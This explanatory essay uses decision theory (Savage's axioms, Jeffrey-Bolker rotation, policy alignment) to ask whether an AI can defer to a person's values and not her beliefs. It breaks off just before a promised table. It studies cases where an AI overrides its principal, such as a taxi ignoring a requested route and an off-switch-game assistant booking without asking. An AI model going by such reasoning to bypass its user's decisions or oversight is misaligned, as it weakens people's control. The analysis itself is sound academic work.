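# Can an AI separate a person's beliefs from their values when deciding what to defer to?

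## What would it mean for an AI to defer to someone's values but not their beliefs?

An AI assistant defers to a person's values but not their beliefs when it pursues what the person wants while relying on its own view of the facts. The idea is common in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. An assistant may have much better information than its user about traffic, medicines or share prices, while the user remains the authority on what is worth having. This assumes that a person's attitudes divide into beliefs and values, and that an AI can tell them apart.

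Suppose a woman asks a self-driving taxi to take the bridge to the airport because she believes the bridge is open. The taxi has received a closure notice, and its software rates the bridge as probably shut. She has fallen asleep, and the taxi reaches the turn before it can consult her.

The taxi could take the bridge because she asked for it. It could take the ring road because she wants to catch a flight and the bridge would probably make her miss it. Or it could take whichever route she would want a taxi with that notice to take, which depends on how much she trusts closure notices. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, provides terms for describing these options precisely.

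### The trip in numbers

The woman is the *principal*, the person the AI acts for. A *state* is a way the world might be, here with the bridge open or shut. An *outcome* is what she ends up with, such as a missed flight. An *act* is a choice that leads to an outcome in each state. The statistician Leonard Savage set decisions up this way in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that this setup separates belief from desire, since people have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes.

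A *subjective probability* measures how strongly a person believes that a state is the actual one, and a *utility* measures how much the person values an outcome. Suppose the woman assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bridge being open, the taxi's software assigns 0.2, and her utilities are as follows.

| Act | Bridge open | Bridge shut | Expected utility, her probabilities | Expected utility, the AI's probabilities |
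|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | arrives early: 100 | misses the flight: 0 | 90 | 20 |
| Take the ring road | arrives just in time: 70 | arrives just in time: 70 | 70 | 70 |

An act's *expected utility* is the average of its utilities across the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a(s))

Here a is an act, s is a state, a(s) is the outcome of a in s, P(s) is her probability for s, u is her utility function, and Σₛ is the sum over all states. The bridge scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 by her probabilities, and 20 if the AI's 0.2 replaces her 0.9. The ring road scores 70 either way, so the bridge is the better choice for anyone with these utilities who thinks it is more than 70% likely to be open.

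The 0 and 100 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer. The score of 70 for arriving just in time places it seven tenths of the way from missing the flight to arriving early.

The table describes outcomes more crudely than the theory allows. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that the description of an outcome must include any further circumstance that would change how much the person values it. The woman might hate being overruled by a machine enough to take 60 points off any trip on which it happens. The ring road would then be worth 10 to her, and the bridge, at 20, would be the better choice even by the AI's probabilities. So if a person cares about having her way, much of what looks like deference to her beliefs can be explained by her utilities.

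### Three rules

Let r be the act the principal requests, e the AI's evidence, and Q(s) the AI's probability for state s given e. The taxi's three options can then be written as three rules.

- Obedience: do r.
- The substitution rule: do the act a that maximises Σₛ Q(s) · u(a(s)).
- Policy alignment: do the act a that maximises Σₛ P(s | a, e) · u(a(s)).

In the last formula, P(s | a, e) is the probability the principal assigns to state s, supposing that the AI has evidence e and takes action a. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the rule in *Policy Alignment* (2018) as an alternative to learning a person's utility function and optimising it.

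If the taxi obeys, it takes the bridge. Under the substitution rule it takes the ring road, which scores 70 against the bridge's 20. Under policy alignment, the route depends on how reliable the woman thinks closure notices are. Suppose she thinks the notice service catches nine in ten real closures and gives a false alarm on one open day in twenty. She initially gave the bridge a 0.9 probability of being open, so she should expect a false notice with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and a correct one with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Given a notice, her probability that the bridge is open is 0.045 / 0.135, or one third. The bridge now scores 33, so the taxi takes the ring road, against her request but in line with her own beliefs about the evidence.

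If she thinks instead that the service gives false alarms on 45% of open days, the same calculation gives her a probability of about 0.82 that the bridge is open. The bridge scores 82, so the taxi takes it. The taxi does this even if its own records show that the service is excellent, unless she would accept those records as evidence. Policy alignment and the substitution rule both let the AI use information that the principal lacks, but policy alignment gives that information only as much weight as she would.

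The slogan that an AI should satisfy human preferences does not determine which of these rules an AI should follow. The woman has a preference for the bridge, which is an act, and a preference for catching her flight, which is an outcome. Her preference for the act depends partly on her beliefs, and if the belief connecting the act to the outcome is false, an AI cannot satisfy both preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes satisfying human preferences as the dominant approach to alignment and criticises it on other grounds.

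Deference can also be conditional. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions two such rules. The AI could defer to the human's beliefs when the human is more likely to be right, or it could defer when the human will believe that it should have deferred. These rules give very different results when a person is wrong about the facts but wants deference anyway, for instance to keep AI systems under human control.

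### The appeal of the substitution rule

In easy cases the substitution rule seems like common sense. *MindHelper* (2026), a study of household robots, includes a scene in which a man named David looks for an apple in the wrong place. The robot infers his goal and his mistake, takes the apple out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. Nobody would want it to defer to his belief about where the apple was. One reader who replied to Demski similarly argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy its user the ticket, even though the user, unaware of what the AI knows, would rather it didn't.

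A harder case is a person who smokes only because they believe that smoking does negligible harm. De Font-Reaulx (2025) describes this case in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes two dangers. An assistant that serves expressed wants will reinforce passing impulses, while one that looks for a person's "true" values may read arbitrary values into their behaviour.

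Much of the formal work on helpful AI assumes the substitution rule without arguing for it. In an *assistance game*, a standard model of a human and a machine working together, both players try to maximise the same reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) both define the game this way. In the second paper, the human knows the objective and the robot has to learn it. The game has only one account of how actions change the world, so the human never acts on a mistaken one.

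The best-known example is the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains it with an assistant deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 18, so the assistant asks. The calculation uses the user's utility and the assistant's probabilities, as in the substitution rule.

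So the assistant in this model defers only because her answer is evidence about her utility. Her answer is good evidence only if she chooses well by her own preferences, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly assume. Neth shows that a small chance of error can reverse the result. If the assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, asking has an expected value of 40.5, compared with 40 for booking without asking. A chance of about 1.2% that her answer misreports her preference is then enough to make the assistant book without asking. Neth is concerned with noisy speech, lying and self-deception, but a false belief about the hotel would make her answer unreliable in the same way.

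*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) addresses the objection that the guarantee that a machine will defer to a human fails once the two disagree about the state of the world. The paper attributes the problem to the assumption that the machine can form its own beliefs independently and then infer only the human's "tastes" from her choices.

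### From preferences to a probability and a utility

In the taxi example, the woman's probability of 0.9 and utility of 70 were given. In practice, someone has to infer these numbers from her preferences, and a classic method is to offer her two choices. The first is between a prize if the bridge is open and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If she is indifferent when 90 of the balls are red, her probability that the bridge is open is 0.9. The second is between arriving just in time for certain and a gamble between arriving early and missing the flight. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives a 70% chance of arriving early, her utility for arriving just in time is 70.

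A *representation theorem* makes this general. It starts from axioms about a person's preferences among acts. One axiom is transitivity: if she likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, she likes a at least as much as c. Another, Savage's sure-thing principle, tells her to ignore any state in which the two acts she is comparing have the same outcome. The theorem is a proof that if her preferences meet all the axioms, there is a probability P and a utility u such that, for any acts a and b,

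she likes a at least as much as b exactly when EU(a) ≥ EU(b).

Such a P and u form a *probability–utility pair*. Savage's theorem yields a single probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. This result assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that, without this assumption, infinitely many other pairs reproduce the same preferences.

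The theorem proves that the woman can be described as maximising expected utility, but not that P and u are her actual beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, someone could satisfy all of Savage's axioms with preferences quite disconnected from what she believes and wants, though reading P and u as her beliefs and desires is probably the best explanation of her preferences. Thoma lists what an observer must assume to infer a person's beliefs and desires from her choices: that the choices reflect her preferences, that those preferences mostly obey the axioms, and that the resulting numbers correspond to real beliefs and desires.

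### Existence, evidence and need

Three questions about this division are easy to confuse. The first is whether people have separate beliefs and values. Thoma calls people realists if they take probability and utility to be real psychological quantities. On that view, there is a fact about how confident the woman is in the bridge, even if her choices never show it. Constructivists take probability and utility to be a convenient summary of preferences, so on their view there is no fact about her confidence beyond her preferences.

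Even a realist may well deny that data can reveal the division between beliefs and values. De Font-Reaulx gives the case of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. An observer who sees only the purchase can't tell which, though Ben knows. Earlier evidence that he hates anchovies would point to a mistake. An AI whose model leaves out mistakes will misread him. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes the general form of this error, in which a person who fails at a task because of a false belief looks like someone who wanted to fail. Constructivists can still disagree with realists, because they can accept a method that picks out exactly one pair of beliefs and values while denying that the pair describes anything in Ben's head.

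Whether an AI needs to separate beliefs from values depends on the rule it follows. To obey, it needs only the request. For policy alignment, it needs the principal's ranking of the things the AI might do, and every pair of probability P and utility u that reproduces her preferences gives the same ranking. Demski counts it as an advantage that the robot never has to disentangle probability from utility. Benavoli and colleagues likewise have their machine learn one overall value for each act from human choices, without splitting it into beliefs and tastes. The machine then learns what the person prefers given what she believes. This does not settle what a better-informed machine should do, and they leave the case of conflicting beliefs to future work. The substitution rule does require the separation, because the AI has to keep u and replace P with Q.

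The substitution rule requires the principal's utility separately from her probabilities, but her preferences fit many probability–utility pairs equally well. Two taxis with the same information about the bridge and the same complete record of her preferences could choose different pairs and take her to the airport by different routes.

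## Do Savage's axioms reveal one probability and one utility?

The probability in Savage's theorem is unique only if we assume that each outcome is worth the same to the person in every state. His axioms do not imply this assumption, and no choice between acts can test it.

### The theorem and its axioms

Savage counts every way of attaching outcomes to states as an act, and imposes seven axioms on a person's preferences among acts. P1 requires a complete and transitive ranking, and P2 is the sure-thing principle. P5 excludes people who are indifferent between everything, and P6 and P7 are technical conditions. If the preferences satisfy all seven, the person ranks acts by their expected utility under some probability P and utility u. No other probability represents the preferences this way, and the only utilities that could replace u are those of the form au + b, where a > 0.

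Savage's original theorem needs infinitely many states. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) uses a close variant that allows finitely many, which simplifies the algebra without changing the uniqueness question.

P3 and P4 are the axioms that connect bets with beliefs. Suppose the woman in the taxi prefers getting outcome x for certain to getting outcome y for certain. P3 requires her to keep that preference inside any event that is not *null*. An event is null if she does not care what she gets in it, and Savage gives such events a probability of zero. So if an act gives her y when the bridge is shut, and that event is not null, changing y to x must improve the act. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) give an everyday violation of P3 in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. A person strolling in the park may prefer to carry an umbrella if it rains and prefer not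 to carry one if the sun shines.

P4 concerns the size of the prize. Suppose the woman would rather receive $100 if the bridge is open than $100 if it rains tomorrow. P4 requires her to make the same choice when the prize is $5 or a box of chocolates. Write xEy for the act that gives x if event E happens and y otherwise. Then for any events E and F, and any outcomes such that she prefers x to y and x′ to y′,

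xEy is at least as good as xFy exactly when x′Ey′ is at least as good as x′Fy′.

P4 lets Savage define belief through betting. The woman thinks E at least as likely as F if she likes a bet on E at least as much as a bet on F for the same prize. Her preference between the bets doesn't depend on which prize he uses.

### Constant acts

Both axioms compare outcomes using *constant acts*, which have the same outcome in every state. Taking the ring road is one, since it gets the woman to the airport just in time whether the bridge is open or shut. Savage's proof assumes that for every outcome, some constant act produces it, although he never lists this among his axioms.

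Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, use Savage's own omelet example to show how strange the assumption is. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. One possible outcome is a six-egg omelet. Its constant act would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts, rather than one for every outcome, are enough for problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes.

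A constant act gives a person the same thing in every state, but that thing may be worth more to her in one state than in another. If the woman plans to spend her money on holiday, $100 may be worth more to her when the bridge is open and she catches her flight. The probabilities that Savage derives from her bets are correct only if the difference in value between the two prizes is the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that uniqueness depends on treating constant acts as having the same utility in every state, and that the axioms do not imply that they do.

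### Rescaling, line by line

Let pₛ be the probability that P gives to state s, and suppose for now that every state has some positive probability. Choose any other probability function q that also gives every state a positive probability. Then define a new utility for each state by multiplying the old one by pₛ/qₛ:

vₛ(x) = (pₛ/qₛ) · u(x)

For any act f, the expected utility comes out as follows.

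EU(f) = Σₛ pₛ · u(f(s))

EU(f) = Σₛ qₛ · (pₛ/qₛ) · u(f(s))

EU(f) = Σₛ qₛ · vₛ(f(s))

The second line multiplies and divides each term by qₛ, and the third replaces (pₛ/qₛ) · u with vₛ. Every act therefore keeps the same expected utility, so every preference between acts stays the same. In the taxi example, P gives a probability of 0.9 that the bridge is open. If we lower this to 0.5, we can preserve the woman's preferences by multiplying all her utilities by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when the bridge is open and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when it is shut.

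| Act | Probability of open 0.9, original utilities | Probability of open 0.5, rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 0 = 90 |
| Take the ring road | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 70 = 70 | 0.5 × 126 + 0.5 × 14 = 70 |

So she may be confident that the bridge is open, or she may have no idea whether it is and care much more about how the trip goes if it's open than if it's closed. An observer who only wants to predict her choices can use either description.

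P3 and P4 cannot exclude the rival pair, since they are conditions on preferences and the preferences have not changed. It is still worth checking them directly. P3 holds because pₛ/qₛ is positive, so vₛ puts outcomes in the same order as u in every state. For P4, compare getting y for certain with the act xEy. Under the rival pair, the improvement in expected utility is

Σ over s in E of qₛ · [vₛ(x) − vₛ(y)] = [u(x) − u(y)] · Σ over s in E of pₛ.

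Because the q's cancel, a person with beliefs q and utilities vₛ prefers to bet on the event that is more probable according to p, whatever the prize. Her bets satisfy P4 and give a consistent order of likelihood, but that order comes from p rather than from her actual beliefs, q.

The uniqueness claim still holds. If the rescaled utility were the same in every state, pₛ/qₛ would have to be too. Since the p's and the q's each add up to 1, that ratio would have to be 1, and q would be p. Savage's theorem therefore identifies the only pair with a state-independent utility, but it doesn't prove that the person has that pair. As Baccelli notes in *Expected Utility in 3D*, an observer could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies the axioms, for instance that all states are equally likely, and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their utilities.

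Choices do reveal some facts about utility. Within any one state, rescaling multiplies all utilities by the same positive factor, so it preserves the order of outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them. Baccelli takes this to mean that choices essentially identify a person's desires but not her beliefs. That is fair if the aim is to measure desires within a state, but choices still don't show how much an outcome in one state is worth compared with an outcome in another, which the substitution rule requires. Her choices fix only the product of probability and utility in each state, up to a common scale and a constant. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) recommends writing this product as a single quantity.

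Watching the woman respond to news does not help either. Suppose she learns that an event has happened and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Karni and Schmeidler note that two descriptions that start from different probabilities end with different probabilities, yet still imply the same preferences after the news.

### Dollars and yen

Rescaling utilities need not be just an algebraic trick. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane give an example in which the original and rescaled utilities are both natural descriptions.

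A dollar is worth 100 yen, 125 yen or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs. A woman whose utility is proportional to the amount of money is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays $1 in a different state and nothing in the others. An observer who treats a dollar as worth the same in every state concludes that she assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

A second observer keeps accounts in yen. The same tickets pay ¥100 in the first state, ¥125 in the second and ¥150 in the third. If a yen is worth the same in every state, her indifference means that

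100 · q₁ = 125 · q₂ = 150 · q₃.

The probabilities must therefore be in the proportions 1/100 : 1/125 : 1/150, and they must add up to 1.

| Exchange rate | Probability if dollars have constant value | Probability if yen have constant value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 = ¥100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| $1 = ¥125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| $1 = ¥150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

Each observer has applied Savage's method correctly and found a "unique" probability, and further bets will not settle their disagreement. If the woman would rather receive ¥1,000 in the first state than in the third, the yen observer takes this as confirmation that she thinks the first state more likely. The dollar observer explains the same preference by the exchange rate, since ¥1,000 is worth $10 in the first state and only $6.67 in the third.

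The axioms do prevent an observer from treating both currencies as constant. She prefers ¥125 to $1 in the first state and $1 to ¥125 in the third, so her preferences violate P3 if the list of outcomes includes both. But the axioms give no reason to choose one currency over the other. Knowing where she shops would help, but her preferences among the tickets don't reveal that. The observer could also use an invented currency. For any q that gives each state a positive probability, the observer could define a unit of account worth qₛ/pₛ dollars in state s, treat that unit as constant, and derive q.

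### Small worlds

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used the same idea to explain a puzzle that Savage had found in his own theory. Nobody can list every state of the world, so people make decisions with a simplified model, which Savage called a *small world*. Each of its states combines many states of the full, or "grand", world, and its outcomes are simplified too. Owning a tennis racquet may be an outcome in a small world, but what a person gets from it depends on further events, so in the grand world owning one is more like an act. Savage found that a person's preferences in a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield different probabilities from those of the grand world.

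A raffle shows how this happens. Suppose Jane thinks a picnic is equally likely to be at the lake or in the park. The organisers will raffle one prize, selling 50 tickets at the lake or 100 in the park. Jane cares only about winning. Ten tickets give her a 20% chance at the lake and a 10% chance in the park, so she would rather have ten tickets if the picnic is at the lake than ten if it is in the park. A small-world model with raffle tickets as outcomes satisfies the axioms, but it gives the lake a probability of 2/3 because it assigns a ticket the same value in both places. A larger model, with the prize as the outcome, gives the lake a probability of 1/2.

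Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane concluded that the small-worlds problem is another case of two descriptions that treat different acts as constant. A more detailed model, as in the raffle, does not necessarily solve the problem. The 1/2 is correct only if the prize is worth the same at the lake as in the park, and an even larger model might show that it isn't. Savage's axioms provide no test for whether a model is detailed enough.

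### Aumann's letter about the sick wife

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more personal example in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 collection. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it in detail. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli supposes that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that his wife wants his opinion before she decides whether to have it. A decision theorist offers him bets of up to $100 on success and failure to find out what he believes. But money may not mean the same to him if his wife dies.

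Baccelli works through four ways in which he might react to her death. In each, $x has a utility of x if she survives.

| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Utility of $x if she dies | Axiom that fails | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, takes fewer risks | √x | P4 | No consistent order of likelihood |
| Ascetic, prefers to have less money | −x | P3 | An impossible event is likelier than her death |
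| Devastated, cares about nothing | the same for every x | None | Her death has probability zero |
| Downhearted, enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | None | Her death is half as likely as her survival |

The cautious and ascetic husbands pose a different problem from rescaling, because no state-independent utility fits their preferences. Suppose the cautious husband thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and he can bet either on her death or on a narrower event, with probability 0.1, in which she survives. For a $100 prize, the bet on the narrower event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a $9 prize, the figures are 0.9 and 1.5. He therefore prefers the bet on the narrower event when the prize is large and the bet on her death when it is small. An observer who sees both choices knows that P4 has failed and that Savage's theorem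 does not apply. Karni and Schmeidler, and Wakker and Zank, show how to represent preferences like these by weakening or dropping P4, but the probabilities are still not unique.

The downhearted husband gives no such warning. He also gives his wife an even chance of surviving, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. A bet that pays $x is therefore worth 0.5 × x to him if it is on her survival and 0.5 × x/2 if it is on her death. His bets fit Savage's theorem, with a probability of 2/3 that she survives. If Mrs Smith relied on that number, his love for her would make her more optimistic about the operation than he is.

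Choices do not even reveal which events a person thinks possible. The devastated husband bets as though his wife were certain to live. As Baccelli notes in *Expected Utility in 3D*, an observer cannot tell a state that a person thinks impossible from one in which nothing matters to her. Her preferences show only that she gives some probability to every state in which she does care what happens.

### Savage's reply

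Savage answered that examples like this one misdescribe the outcomes. Mr Smith gets "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than just $50, and there is nothing odd about valuing these differently. Savage's 1954 book makes the same point with a woman choosing between a tennis racquet and a bathing suit, where the better choice depends on whether a picnic is near water. Savage argues that the outcomes should be experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, instead of possessions.

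This reply rests on a good idea. If the description of an outcome includes everything a person cares about, the outcome's value cannot vary from state to state, which rules out the rescaled utilities by definition. The idea also naturally extends Joyce's rule for describing outcomes.

The constant acts then become impossible. To apply P3 and P4, the decision theorist has to ask Mr Smith how he ranks an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in every state, including the one in which the operation fails. Gaifman and Liu point out that the constant acts in the picnic example would require the woman to enjoy a refreshing swim while she sits on a shadeless beach with her new racquet. If the theorist leaves such acts out, each fully described outcome belongs to only one state. Nothing then connects the value of an outcome in one state with the value of an outcome in another,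 and the observer can infer only the products of probability and utility. Replacing each outcome with a sum of money of equal worth would connect the states again, but only by assuming that money has the same value in every state.

Baccelli also objects that redescription can remove any apparent case of state-dependent utility, including the ordinary ones in insurance economics, where economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. A person's preferences could then never violate P3 or P4. I find redescription convincing as advice about how to describe decisions, but not as a way of measuring beliefs from choices, because it requires choices that nobody can face.

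### Lotteries with known chances

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Aumann published a version of the theory that adds lotteries with known chances, such as draws from an urn. An act in their version leads in each state to a lottery over prizes. This makes measurement much easier, because the theory works with finitely many states and an observer can measure the gaps between a person's utilities within a state without knowing her beliefs about the states. The theory also needs fewer axioms, since requiring the person to rank lotteries the same way in every state replaces both P3 and P4. This requirement is enough because, as Wakker and Zank explain, when two utilities rank all lotteries in the same order, each must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

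That leaves the multiple undetermined, which is what rescaling changes. The urn from the taxi example shows why known chances do not help. The woman was indifferent between betting on an open bridge and betting on a 90% chance of a red ball, which seemed to fix her probability at 0.9. Suppose instead that her probability is 0.5, and that the prize is worth 9 to her if the bridge is open and 1 if it is shut. The bet on the bridge is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The bet on the ball can pay out whether the bridge is open or shut, so it is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.5, and she is still indifferent.

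### Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition

Frank Ramsey had proposed another starting point in an essay published in 1931, more than twenty years before Savage's book. He looked for a proposition to which the person gives a probability of one half and which is *ethically neutral*, meaning that its truth or falsity does not matter to her in itself. That a coin will land heads is a natural candidate. Ramsey could use such a proposition to measure her utilities, and then use those utilities to measure her other probabilities.

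Some of Ramsey's successors identify the proposition by a test on bets. For any two prizes x and y, the person must be indifferent between getting x on heads and y on tails, or the reverse. Baccelli shows that this test is not enough. Suppose she gives heads a probability of 1/3 but values every prize twice as much if the coin lands heads. Getting x on heads and y on tails is then worth 1/3 × 2u(x) + 2/3 × u(y), and the reverse is worth 1/3 × 2u(y) + 2/3 × u(x). Both equal 2/3 × (u(x) + u(y)), so the coin passes the test even though she does not think it is fair.

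Ramsey's own definition is closer to what the argument needs, because it requires her not to care whether the coin lands heads or tails. Baccelli objects that this assumes what is in dispute, that her utilities do not depend on the state. The assumption is very plausible for an ordinary coin, but that judgment rests on general knowledge about people and coins rather than on her bets. The assumption also does not extend to the bridge or to Mr Smith's operation, where people have good reason to care which state is actual.

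Savage's framework cannot represent a preference about how the coin lands, because his acts determine what a person gets in each state, not which state occurs. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory can represent such preferences.

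## Does Jeffrey's decision theory remove the ambiguity?

Jeffrey's theory narrows the ambiguity but does not remove it. Even after an observer has chosen a zero and a unit for measuring value, a complete record of a person's preferences usually does not determine one remaining number. Changing that number changes both the beliefs and the values the observer attributes to her.

### Ranking news instead of acts

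The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published his decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit it and explained the results to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Where Savage's theory ranks acts, Jeffrey's ranks propositions, such as "the bridge is open", "I catch my flight" and "I take the bridge". A person prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that it is true.

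Every proposition A has a probability P(A) and a *desirability* V(A), including propositions about what the person herself will do. As Abram Demski puts it in *Coherent Care*, an option in this theory is an event that the agent can make true. The two numbers obey an averaging rule. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that even the value of Savage's refreshing swim depends on what else might happen, since the swimmer could get cramp. Suppose the swim has a desirability of −20 with cramp and 10 without it, and she expects cramp one time in ten. The swim's desirability is then 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The −20 is also an average, over cases where the cramp passes and cases where she drowns. Bolker assumes that every proposition divides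 further in this way, so in his version of the theory no outcome has a value independent of the person's beliefs.

This is a difficulty for the substitution rule, which needs a utility that contains no beliefs. Broome raises the same difficulty for a proposal in welfare economics that governments should respect people's wants but not their beliefs about probabilities. He does not think it is conclusive, because complete possible worlds might still serve as outcomes.

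For an act a, the averaging rule gives

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · V(a and s)

If the woman's choice of route tells her nothing about the bridge, the formula gives 90 for the bridge and 70 for the ring road, as before. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, stresses that the formula gives the same answer however finely an observer divides up the possibilities. This solves Savage's small-worlds problem. In the raffle example, a model that includes the tickets but not the prize can give a ticket different desirabilities at the lake and in the park, so it agrees with a model that includes the prize.

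Bolker's axioms require a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, plus two further conditions. Under the first, *averaging*, if she prefers A to B and they cannot both be true, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. The second, *impartiality*, is about a test for equal probability. If she ranks two incompatible propositions equally, an observer can test whether they are equally probable by combining each with a third that she ranks higher or lower. If she is indifferent between the two combinations, the original propositions must be equally probable, because the third shifts both averages by the same amount. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition the observer uses. Broome admits that this axiom is hard to motivate without already assuming expected utility, but says the same of Savage's P4.

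### The uniqueness theorem

Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these axioms have a probability P and a desirability V that obey the averaging rule. He also proved which other pairs represent the same preferences. They are the pairs of the form

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · V(A) + d)

V′(A) = (a · V(A) + b) / (c · V(A) + d)

where a, b, c and d are constants that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is positive.
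- c · V(A) + d is positive for every proposition A.
- c · V(T) + d = 1, where T is a tautology, such as "the bridge is open or it isn't".

The new pair obeys the averaging rule because P′(A) and the product P′(A) · V′(A) both add up across incompatible propositions, just as P(A) and P(A) · V(A) do. The ranking stays the same because

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) · (V(A) − V(B)) / [(c · V(A) + d) · (c · V(B) + d)]

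and everything on the right except V(A) − V(B) is positive.

Jeffrey suggested giving the tautology a desirability of zero, so that good news has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. If both pairs follow this convention, b must be 0 and d must be 1. This leaves c free, along with a, which sets the unit.

Suppose the woman thinks her flight is equally likely to leave on time or late, and she assigns a desirability of 1 to leaving on time and −1 to leaving late. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1.

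| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 1 / 1.5 = 2/3 |
| Late | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1 / 0.5 = −2 |
| On time or late | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0 |

Under the first description, she has no idea whether the flight will be late. Under the second, she is fairly confident that it will leave on time but dreads a delay. Under both, she ranks "on time" first, the tautology second and "late" last, and she gives the tautology a value of 0.

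Fixing the unit does not remove the ambiguity. With a = 1.5, "on time" has a desirability of 1 again, "late" drops to −3, and the new probabilities are still 0.75 and 0.25. Joyce writes the transformation in this form to show that c remains free. If 1 and −1 are the best and worst desirabilities in the person's whole ranking, c can be any number strictly between −1 and 1. An observer could then give "on time" any probability between 0 and 1.

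Watching her respond to news doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* shows that once she learns B, the desirability of A becomes V(A and B), provided her basic values stay the same. The original and transformed pairs rank these conjunctions in the same order.

### Beliefs and values as two coordinates

Writers on AI alignment reached the same result in a different way. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov pointed out that an observer can shift and scale a person's utilities until they are all positive and average 1. Multiplying each probability by its utility then gives numbers that also behave like probabilities. In the flight example, the desirabilities 1 and −1 can become 1.5 and 0.5, and the products are 0.75 and 0.25, the transformed probabilities in the table. The ratios of these products to the original probabilities reproduce the woman's preferences,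 but her preferences don't show which of the two sets describes her beliefs.

Scott Garrabrant turned this observation into a picture, which Demski described in 2018. Each proposition A is an arrow from the origin, with horizontal coordinate P(A) and vertical coordinate P(A) · V(A). The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, V(A), so the person prefers the proposition whose arrow has the higher slope. When A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows.

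The flight example has arrows to (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which add up to (1, 0). The transformation moves each tip sideways by half its height, so the arrows now point to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, −0.5), and still add up to (1, 0). Any linear change of coordinates that does not flip the picture over preserves the order of the slopes, as long as every arrow still points to the right. An arrow that pointed left would have a negative probability.

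Demski calls the change a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation because rotating the whole picture produces it. Turning the arrows clockwise by about 27 degrees, then resetting the zero and the unit, gives the same 0.75 and 0.25. The two dimensions were already in Bolker's proof. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explains that preferences satisfying the averaging axiom are impartial exactly when a two-dimensional space can represent them.

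In Demski's own example, a traveller chooses between two paths. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller starts with equal probabilities for all four combinations of world and path. The table applies the same transformation as before, with c = 1/2.

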